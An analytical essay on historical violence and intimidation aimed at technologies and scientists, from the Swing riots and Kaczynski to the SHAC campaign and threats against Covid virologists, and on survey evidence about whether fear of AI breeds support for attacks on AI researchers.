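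Their study compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of those with no recorded threshing machine and in 26.1% of those where the machines had spread. The gap does not prove the machines caused the riots, because farmers may have avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or some other difference between parishes may explain both.

Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers grew less often on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, but they had been no calmer in earlier decades and did not differ noticeably in population density or spending on the poor. The machines are the most likely reason for the difference in riots.

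The study estimates that each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, but this overstates the effect of a single machine because most machines left no record. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had a published advertisement mentioning one. If each recorded machine stands for roughly nine real ones, each real machine led to about 0.7 more riots.

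Threshing machines led to much less rioting where labourers could find other work. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in the more distant half. In a summary for LSE, Caprettini and Voth suggest that governments consider welfare and alternative jobs instead of slowing the technology. Timing also mattered. Griffin points out that farmers in many places had used threshing machines for decades without organised opposition before 1830, when a poor harvest and news of revolutions abroad added to the unrest.

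The rioters burned barns and haystacks and threatened farmers, but killed nobody. Soldiers put down the riots, and the courts held mass trials. *Captain Swing* records 1,976 cases and 252 death sentences. The authorities hanged 19 people, 16 of them for arson, and shipped 481 to Australia and Tasmania.

The riots may have slowed the technology. A 2017 working paper from the same study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that farmers in the affected areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades, and that patenting slowed there too. The published article omits these findings, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the machines' effect on the riots.

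The Swing riots support part of Veilleux-Lepage's theory, since a technology that destroyed livelihoods did cause violence. But they do not support the importance he gives to the accountability gap. Swing and the croppers' attacks were two of the largest outbreaks of violence against technology in British history, and in both the attackers knew who was responsible. Labourers knew which farmer owned a threshing machine, and the croppers knew who owned each mill.

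### Small groups that attacked property

The French group CLODO attacked computer companies and offices between 1980 and 1983, mostly around Toulouse. Haynes counts about six successful attacks and two failures. Tréguer's *Résister aux sociétés de contrôle, subvertir l'informatique dominante* (2019) places the group among technically skilled activists who opposed how governments and companies were introducing computers. Its members said they worked with computers. If so, they knew people in the industry whom they could have attacked, but they attacked equipment instead.

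CLODO then vanished, and its members' identities remain unknown. Its first attacks were in April 1980, so it cannot have begun the way one account describes, with supporters of a campaign against a nuclear plant at Golfech turning to sabotage after the campaign stalled in 1981. Many people in France shared CLODO's suspicion of computers. *Has oido hablar de CLODO*, a Spanish pamphlet, cites a 1979 newspaper poll in which 67% of respondents distrusted computing and thought it dangerous. The figure is second-hand, but if it is roughly right, widespread fear of a technology produced only one tiny group of saboteurs.

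The Earth Liberation Front also directed its attacks at property. Environmentalists founded it in Brighton, England, in 1992, and anyone could act in its name by following its guidelines, which told members to take precautions against harming people. The cell that burned part of the Vail ski resort in its name had no mass following.

In May 2001 they burned the University of Washington's Center for Urban Horticulture because they believed that Toby Bradshaw, a scientist who studied poplars there, was genetically engineering the trees. Bradshaw said he was not. The fire destroyed his office and colleagues' research. Nobody was hurt, but a group that refuses to kill can still misunderstand a researcher's work, target them for it and destroy years of research.

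The attacks on 5G phone masts in 2020 had almost no organisation behind them. A false rumour had spread that 5G caused or worsened Covid-19. That April, Britain's mobile industry reported about 50 fires at masts and other equipment, and about 80 cases of abuse against telecoms engineers. Lubrano discusses attacks on 5G networks as part of far-right violence against technology, but the rumour also reached people who did not hold far-right views. The fires became rarer as police made arrests and public attention shifted elsewhere.

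Within weeks, a rumour had directed some people's fear at 5G. Angry people abused engineers because they could find them working in the street, although these engineers had not designed 5G or decided to build it.

### Attackers who chose people

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor living alone in Montana, targeted people with bombs between 1978 and 1995, killing three and injuring 23. He believed that industrial society was destroying human freedom and wanted it to collapse. In 1993 he injured Charles Epstein, a geneticist, and David Gelernter, a computer scientist, in attacks two days apart. He also bombed two computer shops, killing the owner of one, Hugh Scrutton, in 1985.

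Besides Scrutton, he killed an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist. None of the three was a scientist. His bombs often injured people other than the intended victim, such as a secretary at Vanderbilt University who opened a parcel meant for a computer scientist. The lobbyist, Gilbert Murray, was killed by a bomb addressed to his predecessor. An attack on an AI researcher could just as easily hurt an assistant, a colleague or someone in the post room.

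Kaczynski had no organisation and little popular support, and investigators failed to identify him for 17 years. In 1995 newspapers published his long essay against technology, and his brother David recognised the ideas and told the FBI. Lubrano notes that Kaczynski has since become popular with several kinds of extremists, so his influence grew after he could no longer attack anyone.

The eco-extremist network Individualists Tending Towards the Wild admired Ted Kaczynski. In August 2011 it sent a bomb that injured two academics at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City, and condemned nanotechnology in its statement. Lubrano also holds the network responsible for the killing of a Mexican scientist that year and for a parcel bomb delivered in 2017 to the home of Óscar Landerretche, who led Chile's state copper company.

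The network's claims are unreliable. In 2017 it claimed to have killed Lesvy Berlín Osorio, a young woman whose body was found on a university campus in Mexico City, but a court later convicted her boyfriend of the murder. Its total of 48 attacks may therefore be too high. It had no mass following, and it's unclear why its activity declined.

In May 2012 two Italian anarchists shot and wounded Roberto Adinolfi, the head of the nuclear engineering company Ansaldo Nucleare, in Genoa. They belonged to a cell of the Informal Anarchist Federation, and both went to prison. Eleven months earlier, about 94% of voters in a national referendum had rejected a return to nuclear power in Italy. Opponents of nuclear power had already won decisively, so the shooting is strong evidence that political success will not stop every attacker. Adinolfi's company also worked abroad, and his attackers wanted far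 more than a change in Italian energy policy.

### How much the size of a group explains

The cases support only half of the proposed pattern. Broad movements mostly avoided killing people, but small groups and unorganised attackers damaged property about as often as they attacked people.

| Case | Who acted | Popular support | Main targets | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–16 | Textile workers and neighbours | Very strong locally | Machines, but also some employers and officials | Troops and executions, perhaps also better trade |
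| Swing Riots, 1830–32 | Farm labourers and craftsmen | Strong in many villages | Threshing machines, barns and crops | Troops and mass trials |
| CLODO, 1980–83 | Small secret group | Some shared fears, no known following | Computers and offices | Unknown |
| Kaczynski, 1978–95 | One man | Very little at the time | Academics, computer sellers and others | His brother identified him |
| Earth Liberation Front, from 1992 | Small cells | Little | Buildings and vehicles | Arrests, with an informer's help, broke up the main American cell |
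| Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, from 2011 | Small secret network | Very little | Mostly people, including scientists | Unclear, but it became less active |
| Adinolfi shooting, 2012 | Two men | Little for the shooting, much for ending nuclear power | One executive | Arrests |
| 5G fires, 2020 | Scattered individuals and small groups | Some belief in the rumour | Masts, with abuse of engineers | Arrests and fading attention |

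Broad movements have practical reasons to avoid killing. The Luddites depended on neighbours who would keep quiet about a broken machine but might not protect a murderer. They also wanted concessions that employers could grant. Kaczynski had no supporters to lose, and no employer or government could have met his demands.

Among the small groups, beliefs about whom they could rightly attack explain more about their violence than size does. The Earth Liberation Front told its members not to harm people, while Kaczynski and the Mexican network considered scientists guilty because of their work. A researcher assessing a new group hostile to AI would therefore learn more from what it says about researchers than from how many members it has.

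Horsfall's murder is the clearest exception among the broad movements. It came after legal appeals and an assault on a fortified mill had failed. Attackers could similarly turn to AI companies' employees if the companies protected their data centres heavily but left their staff exposed. However, the Luddites already hated Horsfall for his own conduct, and few researchers are as prominent in a local dispute as he was.

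### Nuclear power and the technologies that history leaves out

Nuclear power provoked enormous protests but relatively little violence against its scientists and engineers, even though many thousands of them worked in the industry and their employers were easy to find. More than 100,000 people demonstrated against it in Bonn in October 1979, and activists in several countries occupied building sites and sometimes fought the police. Like some opponents of AI, they feared a disaster that could kill huge numbers of people.

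The worst exceptions were killings by armed groups that had formed for other reasons. ETA, which fought for Basque independence, murdered the chief engineer of the Lemóniz nuclear plant, José María Ryan, in 1981, and the project's director, Ángel Pascual, in 1982. In 1986 West Germany's Red Army Faction killed Karl Heinz Beckurts and his driver. Beckurts was a physicist who directed research at Siemens and had earlier run a nuclear research centre.

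ETA is also the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that popular support restrains killing. It had considerable support in the Basque Country and acted alongside a mass campaign against the plant, which never opened. Its violence may have contributed to this, though Spain stopped building several other reactors at about the same time. Many Basques marched in protest at Ryan's murder, so people who supported ETA or opposed the plant did not necessarily support killing engineers.

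A group with experience of violence could similarly take up opposition to AI, as the Vulkangruppe may have done in Berlin. A peaceful campaign can't prevent this by disciplining its own members.

The campaign against genetically modified crops in Britain followed a similar course. Protesters destroyed trial fields in the late 1990s, and in 2000 a jury acquitted Greenpeace activists who had done so openly. Scientists lost experiments, but the campaign did not escalate to physical attacks on them.

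The study of the Swing Riots largely avoids the bias of looking only at violent cases, because it includes parishes that had no riot. Even among parishes with recorded threshing machines, about 74% had none.

Publicity was as uneven for older attacks as for recent ones, which also creates a bias in the other direction. Lubrano points out that most earlier victims of anti-technology violence were not famous and few attacks were fatal, so the attacks received little attention.

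## What campaigns against scientists show

Machine-breakers and saboteurs seldom made scientists their main targets, but other campaigns have. Opponents of animal experiments went to researchers' homes in Britain and California for years. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an armed soldier waited outside a virologist's house. American officials have demanded the private correspondence of virologists and climate scientists. These campaigns killed very few people, but they led some researchers to stop their work and others to stop talking about it.

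### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

In 1999 British activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, then the world's largest contractor for animal testing. Huntingdon needed shareholders, banks, customers and suppliers, but most of them could manage without Huntingdon and had little reason to put up with protests for its sake. SHAC identified them and published their details, and other activists decided for themselves what to do with the information.

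*The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020) reports that more than 250 companies cut ties with Huntingdon Life Sciences. In July 2001, Huntingdon was reportedly hours from bankruptcy when the British government arranged for the Bank of England to rescue it.

Many of the protests were lawful, including about 850 demonstrations outside Huntingdon's two main British sites between 2000 and 2002. But activists also targeted people at home. In 2001 the pharmaceutical industry's trade association recorded 135 visits to private homes, 60 cases of property damage and seven attacks that caused slight injuries. Some activists burned cars in driveways or threatened to harm people's children. Others wrote to neighbours, falsely claiming that someone with links to Huntingdon was a paedophile. The Independent's *Animal rights group ends 15-year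 campaign against experiments at Huntingdon* also reports hoax bombs and sanitary towels that the senders said were contaminated with the AIDS virus. In February 2001 an attacker hit Huntingdon's chief executive, Brian Cass, over the head with a pick-axe handle outside his home.

Fear of the activists sometimes had more effect than what they did. One activist told Ellefsen and Busher that about ten protesters went to a reception for investors in London, where one kicked over a table of champagne. The next day he read in the Financial Times that terrified witnesses had seen activists attacking people, and the host company then dropped Huntingdon. He may have exaggerated the story over the years, but it suggests how a small group could influence a large business that had little at stake.

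AI companies would be harder to isolate, because their main suppliers earn enormous sums from them. A caterer, a small recruitment firm or an employee with a family might still give in to pressure.

### Why the activists did not kill anyone

SHAC's supporters knew where their targets lived and often had the opportunity to kill them, but in 15 years none did. They rarely assaulted anyone unless somebody tried to stop them damaging property. Ellefsen and Busher, who interviewed 20 of the campaign's organisers, think that activists held back for practical and moral reasons. The secret cells relied on the public campaign to choose targets and win sympathy, and a killing would have damaged the public campaign. Many activists also believed they should avoid harming humans as well as animals, though some defined harm so narrowly that they considered arson acceptable.

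In 2004 a separate group went further and dug up the remains of an elderly woman whose son-in-law co-owned a farm that bred guinea pigs for laboratories. The owners eventually agreed to stop breeding the animals, but nobody repeated the tactic because it had disgusted the public and many activists. A former prisoner from the movement called it a "master stroke" in the short term and a public relations disaster in the long term.

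Early success also discouraged more serious violence, because activists thought they could win without the letter bombs that some of their predecessors had used. This partly supports the view that people who are getting results stay moderate. But SHAC got its results partly through intimidation, so success also gave activists a reason to keep intimidating people. A movement against AI that won by harassing researchers would probably keep harassing them.

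The interviews are limited evidence because most of the activists came from the public side of the campaign, and Ellefsen and Busher had not asked them directly about restraint. Former prisoners may also prefer to remember their movement as principled. However, the evidence that there were no killings doesn't depend on their memories. Neither of the practical reasons would restrain a lone attacker with no public campaign to protect.

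### Attacks on University of California researchers

In August 2006 Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), sent an email headed "You win" to the Animal Liberation Front, a loose network of secret activists. *Researcher vows to stop using animals* (Erlandson, 2006) reported his promise to stop experimenting on animals. Protesters had demonstrated at his home and given his neighbours leaflets about his work. According to the network's press office, he asked it to remove his name from websites and leave his family alone.

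Activists had also shown what they might do to him. That summer the Front claimed to have left a Molotov cocktail at the home of his colleague Lynn Fairbanks, UPI (2006) reported. The attackers had actually left it on an elderly neighbour's doorstep, according to a university summary cited by LAist. They later destroyed two vehicles at another wrong address while looking for a UCLA obesity researcher. People who lived near a researcher were therefore in danger even if they had nothing to do with animal experiments.

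Ringach's decision did not protect his colleagues. In June 2007 Arthur Rosenbaum, a UCLA eye specialist, found an unexploded bomb under his car. That October intruders broke a window at a UCLA neuroscientist's home and flooded the house with a garden hose, causing at least $20,000 of damage, according to The Scientist's *Animal rights group targets neuroscientist*. In August 2008 a firebomb slightly injured David Feldheim, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Working on mice rather than monkeys, the most controversial subjects, had not kept him safe. He told reporters that he feared for his family, according to Newser's *Firebombed researcher fears animal rights activists*.

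The Foundation for Biomedical Research, which supports animal research, counted 36 incidents nationwide in 2008, 21 of them in California. It had counted four or five in the state over the previous two years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Animal-rights activists get personal in wave of California attacks*. Activists may have concluded from Ringach's email that intimidation worked, but the timing alone doesn't show that the email encouraged them.

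Ringach was unusual in giving up his experiments. Most targeted researchers carried on, according to American Scientist's *Winners and Losers in the Animal Research Wars*. Ringach later defended animal research in public.

### What ended the attacks, and what it cost

The police and courts did most to end the British campaign. Huntingdon obtained an injunction in 2003 under a law written mainly to deal with stalkers. Such a court order can ban protesters from coming near a laboratory or an employee's house, and protesters who disobey can go to prison. The Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 then made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use threats or certain other unlawful acts to make a supplier abandon an animal research organisation.

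On 1 May 2007 about 700 police officers raided 32 addresses in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands and arrested 30 people, including SHAC's founders. Prosecutors relied mainly on the older offence of conspiracy to blackmail, which carried up to 14 years, so the new law was not the main reason for the heaviest sentences. In 2009 a judge sentenced one founder to 11 years. Ellefsen (2016), in *Judicial opportunities and the death of SHAC*, attributes the campaign's collapse to a combination of controls on protest, new offences, the removal of its leaders and long periods in which activists could not take part.

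As the threat receded, companies began to work with Huntingdon again, according to Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The 'Radical Flank Effect'*. This suggests that many had cut ties out of fear rather than conviction. SHAC disbanded in 2014, and some activists turned to promoting veganism and winning public support.

The authorities' response also harmed peaceful protesters. Lawful protests against animal research declined along with crimes after 2006. In 2012 armed anti-terrorism police raided activists, and prosecutors then accused some of them of offences as minor as spray-painting slogans. Some of the secret cells also became more dangerous at first. One former organiser told Ellefsen and Busher that clandestine attacks grew more serious as the authorities increasingly restricted public protest. This supports Abrams and Lubrano's warning about treating opponents as a threat,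 but only for part of the period, since the violence eventually declined too.

The American evidence is weaker. In November 2006 Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which strengthened a 1992 law. The new act covered threats and vandalism that put people connected with an animal business, or their relatives, in reasonable fear of death or serious injury. Yet attacks in California increased after it passed. A 2008 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Animal rights terrorism*, complained that the FBI had not caught anyone since then. The most important American case against SHAC's supporters used the 1992 law. In March 2006, before the new act passed, a New Jersey jury convicted six of them and their organisation, partly because their website published targets' personal details and encouraged illegal attacks.

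Prosecutors used the new act in 2009 against four people who had protested at the homes of University of California researchers. A judge dismissed the case the following year because prosecutors had not specified clearly enough in the indictment what each defendant was accused of doing. Civil-liberties lawyers had warned that the law was vague enough to frighten lawful protesters. Its vagueness helped neither the accused, who had spent more than a year facing terrorism charges, nor the researchers, who saw nobody convicted.

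Scientists also began to defend their work openly. After arsonists destroyed his car in March 2009, the UCLA neuroscientist David Jentsch organised a rally under the slogan "Research Yes, Terror No" (Los Angeles Times, *Scientists, supporters rally at UCLA for animal research*). He copied the idea from Pro-Test, a British group founded in 2006. Many researchers had kept quiet to avoid attention, but Jentsch told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that "being silent wasn't making us feel safer". The rally may have made his colleagues feel less alone, but there is little evidence that it deterred attackers.

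### The virologist and the soldier

In May 2021, Jürgen Conings, a military shooting instructor with far-right views, took heavy weapons from his barracks and waited three hours for Marc Van Ranst outside his house. Van Ranst, a virologist who advised the Belgian government on Covid-19, had come home early from work and was already inside with his wife and 12-year-old son. The authorities moved the family to a safe house, where they were still living nearly three weeks later when Van Ranst spoke to the BBC (*Belgium's Van Ranst*, 2021).

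Conings had access to a weapons store even though he was on a terrorism watch list. He left a note complaining that "the so-called political elite and now also the virologists" decided how people should live. The note is a clear example of how a populist can count scientists among the elite. Van Ranst held no elected office, but he appeared on television almost every day to discuss restrictions that affected everybody.

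Hundreds of police officers and soldiers searched for Conings. The Conversation reported that prosecutors charged him in his absence with attempted murder. In June a passer-by found his body in the woods, and prosecutors said he appeared to have shot himself.

A Facebook group supporting Conings attracted nearly 50,000 members before Facebook closed it. Van Ranst found this more disturbing than Conings himself. In Voxweb's *Virologist Marc Van Ranst confronts conspiracy theories head on*, he describes the members as 50,000 people who thought shooting him was a great idea. That surely overstates how many wanted him shot, since joining took one click and some members may have been angry about lockdowns or curious about the manhunt. Others did want him dead, and he says some placed bets on when Conings would kill him.

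No second gunman is known to have come from the group, which is consistent with McCauley and Moskalenko's distinction between radical opinion and radical action. The group formed after Conings disappeared, so its support can't have prompted him to act. But it could have encouraged an imitator by showing that a man who hunted a scientist would have thousands of admirers.

The threat also affected scientists whom Conings had not named. In the neighbouring Netherlands, members of the government's pandemic advisory team appeared in public less often and became more careful about what they said, according to NL Times' *Pandemic experts more guarded about what they say after threats* (2021). The Irish Times' *When criticism of top Covid-19 advisers turns into a terror campaign* reported that opponents of the team's best-known member, Jaap van Dissel, falsely called him a paedophile. SHAC's supporters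 had told the same lie about people linked to Huntingdon. Harassers probably use it because it turns neighbours against the victim whatever they think about the cause.

### How common harassment is

Surveys of scientists have found a lot of harassment, but most of these surveys reached people who were especially likely to have experienced it. In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed 321 scientists in 20 countries who had spoken publicly about Covid-19. Threats of physical or sexual violence had been made against 22% of them, and 15%, or 47 people, had received death threats. Six had been physically attacked, according to Times Higher Education. More than 40% reported emotional or psychological distress.

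Nature found many of its respondents through science media centres, which put journalists in touch with experts. The survey is therefore weak evidence about researchers who never give interviews. Scientists who had received death threats may also have been more willing to answer.

The journal Science used a broader sample the next year and found less harassment. It invited 9,585 researchers who had published on Covid-19, and 38% of the 510 who replied reported at least one type of attack. Scimex's *Half of Covid-19 researchers say they never experienced harassment* says that only a small minority experienced intense harassment, though two people had moved to a safe house. About 95% of those invited did not reply, so the result depends heavily on who chose to answer. In the very unlikely case that none of the non-respondents had experienced an attack, the share among everyone invited would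 be only 2%.

| Survey | Who answered | Result | Main reason for caution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature, 2021 | 321 scientists who had discussed Covid-19 in public | 15% had received death threats | Left out scientists who had not spoken publicly | Times Higher Education |
| Science, 2022 | 510 authors of Covid-19 research | 38% reported some kind of attack | About 5% of those invited replied | Scimex |
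| Global Witness, 2023 | 468 climate scientists | 39% had experienced online abuse | People with bad experiences may have been likelier to reply | PBS |
| Griffith University, 2020 | 2,086 scientists in many fields | 41% had experienced intimidation in five years | 2.9% replied, and much of the intimidation came from colleagues or managers | Peetz and colleagues |

The percentages in the table are not comparable because they cover things as different as rude messages, budget cuts and death threats. A representative study by the Finnish researcher Atte Oksanen and his colleagues gives a better estimate of ordinary harassment, finding that 30% of researchers had experienced some form of it. Elephant in the Lab's *When scientists are targeted* reports this result alongside other research in which severe attacks were rare. Harassment is therefore common even in a careful sample, but the rate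 of death threats in Nature's survey is probably far above the rate for scientists in general.

Prominent scientists seem to face more abuse. In the climate survey, by the campaign group Global Witness, 49% of scientists who had published more than ten papers reported abuse, compared with 39% of all respondents, according to PBS's *39% of Climate Scientists Report Online Harassment* (2023). Science also found more harassment among researchers who received attention in the news or on social media, or who advised governments. In Nature's survey, which covered only scientists who had spoken publicly, 81% reported at least occasional personal attacks, according to Scimex. That is about twice the share in Science's broader sample, though the surveys are not directly comparable.

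If the same holds for AI, a researcher who testifies or gives interviews is at greater risk of abuse than a colleague in the same job who does not. Researchers who publicly warn about AI would then be among the most exposed, although many opponents of AI agree with them.

### Demands for records and public hearings

Officials can put pressure on a scientist without threatening anyone. In April 2010 Ken Cuccinelli, Virginia's Republican attorney general, ordered the University of Virginia to hand over documents about Michael Mann, a climate scientist who had worked there from 1999 to 2005. Cuccinelli used a law against defrauding taxpayers, which let him demand evidence before filing a lawsuit. The order covered all of Mann's correspondence with various colleagues, among much else, according to the ACLU of Virginia's *Rector and Visitors of the University of Virginia v. Cuccinelli (amicus)*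 (2010).

The university refused the demands and won in court. A county judge rejected them that August because Cuccinelli had not adequately described the suspected wrongdoing, and Virginia's Supreme Court upheld the result in March 2012. The university spent $570,698 from private funds on the case (University of Virginia, 2012), a sum Mann could hardly have paid himself.

The Supreme Court ruled for the university because it was a state agency, and the law did not let the attorney general make such demands of state agencies. Many academics saw the result as a victory for academic freedom, but the court's narrower reasoning would not protect a researcher at a private AI company. Companies can resist in other ways, such as by objecting that a demand is too broad, and they can afford good lawyers. But those lawyers represent the company, whose interests may differ from those of an employee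 who has criticised it.

Congressional investigators had more success obtaining scientists' messages. In July 2023 a Republican-led House subcommittee questioned the virologists Kristian Andersen and Robert Garry about a paper they had published early in the pandemic, which argued that the virus had not come from a laboratory. Republicans accused them of writing it to please Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, which both denied. Private messages showed that Andersen had at first thought a laboratory origin likely, so it was reasonable to ask why the paper argued otherwise. The virologists reasonably answered that they had changed their minds as they examined the evidence, as scientists are supposed to do.

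Another investigation led to a conviction. David Morens, a former senior adviser to Fauci, appeared before the same subcommittee in May 2024. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty over his attempts to conceal emails about the origins of the pandemic (Carlson and Stein, 2026, *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records*). The charge was one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States (Etzel, 2026, *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy*). Morens was charged because he hid records from the public, and he would not have faced that charge merely for being wrong about the virus.

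His case is a good reason not to treat every subpoena as harassment. A hearing can expose misconduct that scientists and their employers would prefer to hide. It becomes a way to target a scientist when officials have no specific suspicion, demand years of correspondence, or use the session mainly to accuse someone on camera. Lawmakers who investigate AI companies could expose misconduct or target researchers, and some may do both in the same hearing.

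### When a politician names a scientist

Several scientists say that politicians' attacks led to threats against them. Fauci told the House subcommittee in June 2024 that death threats increased whenever a member of Congress or a media figure publicly blamed him for deaths. He had complained of much the same thing to Senator Rand Paul two years earlier, after police in Iowa stopped a man with a rifle who allegedly planned to kill Fauci. The Brussels Times' *Fugitive soldier manhunt* reports that Van Ranst blamed the far-right party Vlaams Belang and other right-wing politicians for making insults and threats against him seem acceptable.

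A politician can give a scientist's name to millions of people who had never heard it and tell them that this person is responsible for their suffering. Anyone who already wants revenge then knows whom to look for. Supporters may also send abuse because they think a leader they admire would approve.

But their testimony does not show how much difference politicians make. Politicians usually criticise scientists who are already in the news, and fame attracts threats anyway. The man in Iowa allegedly had a list that included former presidents as well as Fauci, so Paul's speeches may not have influenced him. Mann received a letter containing a harmless white powder four months after Cuccinelli's demands, but he had already faced months of abuse because hackers had published his emails in November 2009.

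A better study would count the threats scientists received in the weeks before and after a politician named them, and compare them with equally prominent scientists no politician had named. Employers and police could supply the records. Fauci's account of repeated increases is more persuasive than a single threat after a single speech, but it is one man's recollection, and his position was extraordinary.

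The effect could be larger for someone obscure. Fauci would have been famous even without his critics in Congress. If a senator named a little-known AI researcher on television, the researcher might go from no threats to hundreds in a day, without bodyguards or experience of public life.

Scientists who depend on the state for protection can also lose it when the government changes. In January 2025, President Trump ended Fauci's government security and said that Fauci could hire his own.

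### Whether scientists fall silent or leave

Harassment makes some scientists speak less, although many continue. In Nature's survey, those who received the most abuse were the most likely to say that it had greatly affected their willingness to talk to the media. Yet 85% of all respondents described their dealings with the media as always or mostly positive. Some scientists, including Jentsch, have responded to attacks by speaking more. Abuse can still harm the work of those who carry on. Among climate scientists who had experienced it, 48% reported a loss of productivity, according to PBS.

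Fewer than one in ten of the harassed researchers in Science's survey received legal, technical, security or mental health support from their institutions.

Support from managers may make intimidated scientists much more likely to stay in their jobs. Peetz, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *Stress and Quits Among Intimidated Scientists*, asked scientists about the most serious intimidation they had experienced and whether it had led them to leave their jobs. Among those who had asked senior managers for help, 4% of those who found them supportive had left, compared with 21% of those who did not. These figures come from only about 200 people, and someone who resigned in anger may remember management less kindly. Still, the gap remained when scientists who were often stressed were separated from those who were not.

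Online abuse caused less stress than most other kinds of intimidation. Scientists were more likely to quit if they had experienced pressure over their work. About 20% of those whose employers had told them what they could say about research had left, as had 18% of those who had faced actual or threatened cuts to their budgets or contracts. Some of the second group may have lost their jobs rather than chosen to leave. The results suggest that a political campaign could drive out more researchers by frightening their employers than by abusing the researchers online.

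All these surveys probably underestimate how many people leave. In 2020, Peetz and colleagues sent 90,000 survey invitations to email addresses on papers published between 2012 and 2018, and about 20,000 never arrived. Some of those addresses must have belonged to people who had already left their institutions. The survey also could not reach students who chose another career. After vandals caused more than $2 million of damage at the University of Minnesota in 1999, Richard Bianco, a research official there, told American Scientist that the money was "the least of our problems", because the attack would discourage young people from going into science.

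## Whether fear of AI becomes support for violence

Americans who fear technology are more likely than others to support political violence, though most of them almost certainly reject it. A study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* (2026), which GNET quotes, found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among US adults. "Robust" usually means that a link persists when researchers change how they analyse the data, but it can still be small. The finding also concerns political violence in general, so people who fear technology and support violence may be thinking of politicians rather than engineers.

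So many people fear AI that few of them can support violence. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) found that 49.2% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people at work. In Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026), a survey of 504 adults published a month after the attack on Sam Altman's home, about 7% thought it acceptable to physically assault someone for a political cause they agreed with. Even if all of that 7% feared AI, they would be only about one in seven of those who do.

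Fear and approval could still be linked, given those figures. If 10% of people who feared AI approved of such an assault, and 4% of everyone else did, the total would be about 7%. People who feared AI would be two and a half times as likely to approve as everyone else, but 90% of them would not.

### What else frightened people have in common

Fear of technology may not be what makes these people approve of violence. Researchers have developed a scale that combines attitudes to social media and AI with worries about modern life, and found that people with negative views of one tend to have negative views of the others. They report in DC Journal that most of their 1,350 participants fell in the middle of the scale. Lonely people and those who distrust the establishment tended to have more negative views. People's scores on the scale predicted their positions on policies such as breaking up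 large technology companies better than party loyalty did.

People who were more hostile to technology were also more likely to support "contentious" action against technology companies. Social scientists use that term for tactics ranging from boycotts to sabotage, so supporting such action doesn't necessarily mean supporting violence.

Loneliness is also associated with approval of political violence, at least among young men. Gallup found that 45% of men aged 18 to 29 who always or often felt lonely said political violence was sometimes acceptable, compared with 25% of equally lonely women of that age. *How Emotional Traits and Practices Lead to Support* (Anastasio, Perliger and Shortland, 2023) linked aspects of anger and anxiety to support for violence in a survey of 1,202 people. A lonely, anxious young man might therefore dislike AI and excuse violence without either attitude causing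 the other.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare people who are equally lonely, anxious and distrustful but differ in how much they fear technology. Better still, they could follow the same people for several years to see whether their views on violence change after AI affects their jobs. Either study should also account for hardship and powerlessness, which could make people both fear AI and excuse violence. Hruschka's *Radicalization in Context* found that, across more than 50 countries, people were more likely to justify terrorism when they faced material hardship, and less likely when they felt socially connected and in control of their lives.

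### Populism and giving up on politics

Populist attitudes are among the strongest known predictors of support for violence. In *Who Supports Political Violence?*, Armaly and Enders compared many psychological, political and social characteristics of Americans and found that the strongest predictors were populism, authoritarianism, white identity and a sense of being a victim. Anxiety, conspiratorial thinking and feelings of powerlessness also predicted support.

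The political scientist James Piazza used a December 2022 survey of 1,393 Americans to try to explain the link between populism and support for violence. *Fear of social change and political illiberalism mediate populism's link to support* (Dolan, 2023) suggests that populists may be more open to violence partly because they fear social change and prefer strong leaders with few limits on their power. AI could easily add to that fear, since its makers promise to change how nearly everyone works. But one survey cannot establish which attitude came first, and people who already approve of violence may find populism attractive.

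Feeling ignored also seems to matter. In a study reported by PsyPost, anger predicted support for antisocial political behaviour mainly among people who doubted that officials cared about their opinions. This behaviour included harassing opponents online and sending threatening messages to party leaders. Such acts are much closer than a bombing to what AI researchers are likely to face.

UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence*, which followed the same Americans over time, similarly reports that people who said they had given up on politics became more supportive of violence, while those whose finances had improved became less so. Both results fit the view that people who can get what they want through politics have less reason to excuse violence. They also suggest that well-paid new jobs might reduce support for violence, though losing money does not necessarily increase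 it.

However, not everyone who turns away from politics becomes more tolerant of violence. *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey in four European countries in which people who felt that society excluded their group were more likely to support violence. One kind of political alienation strengthened that link and another weakened it. Officials who regard every disaffected opponent of AI as a potential extremist would therefore be wrong about many of them.

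### The killing of Brian Thompson

People may approve of a particular attack even if they say they reject violence in general. In December 2024, about a week after a gunman killed the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, Emerson College asked 1,000 registered voters whether the killer's actions were acceptable. 17% said they were acceptable and 68% said they were unacceptable. Among voters under 30, 41% called them at least somewhat acceptable, and about as many called them unacceptable.

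The figure for young voters is imprecise. If about 150 of the 1,000 respondents were under 30, the margin of error would be roughly eight percentage points either way. Some respondents may also have used the question to express anger at health insurers, without wanting anyone else to be shot. But even the low end of the margin of error, about 33%, is a lot of support for a murder.

Young people are also less firmly opposed to violence when no particular victim is named. In late 2025 the polling organisation PRRI (2026) asked respondents whether people who shared their political beliefs would be justified in killing an opponent. Of those aged 18 to 29, 59% completely disagreed, compared with 84% of those aged 65 or over. The remaining young respondents included people who mostly disagreed or had no view.

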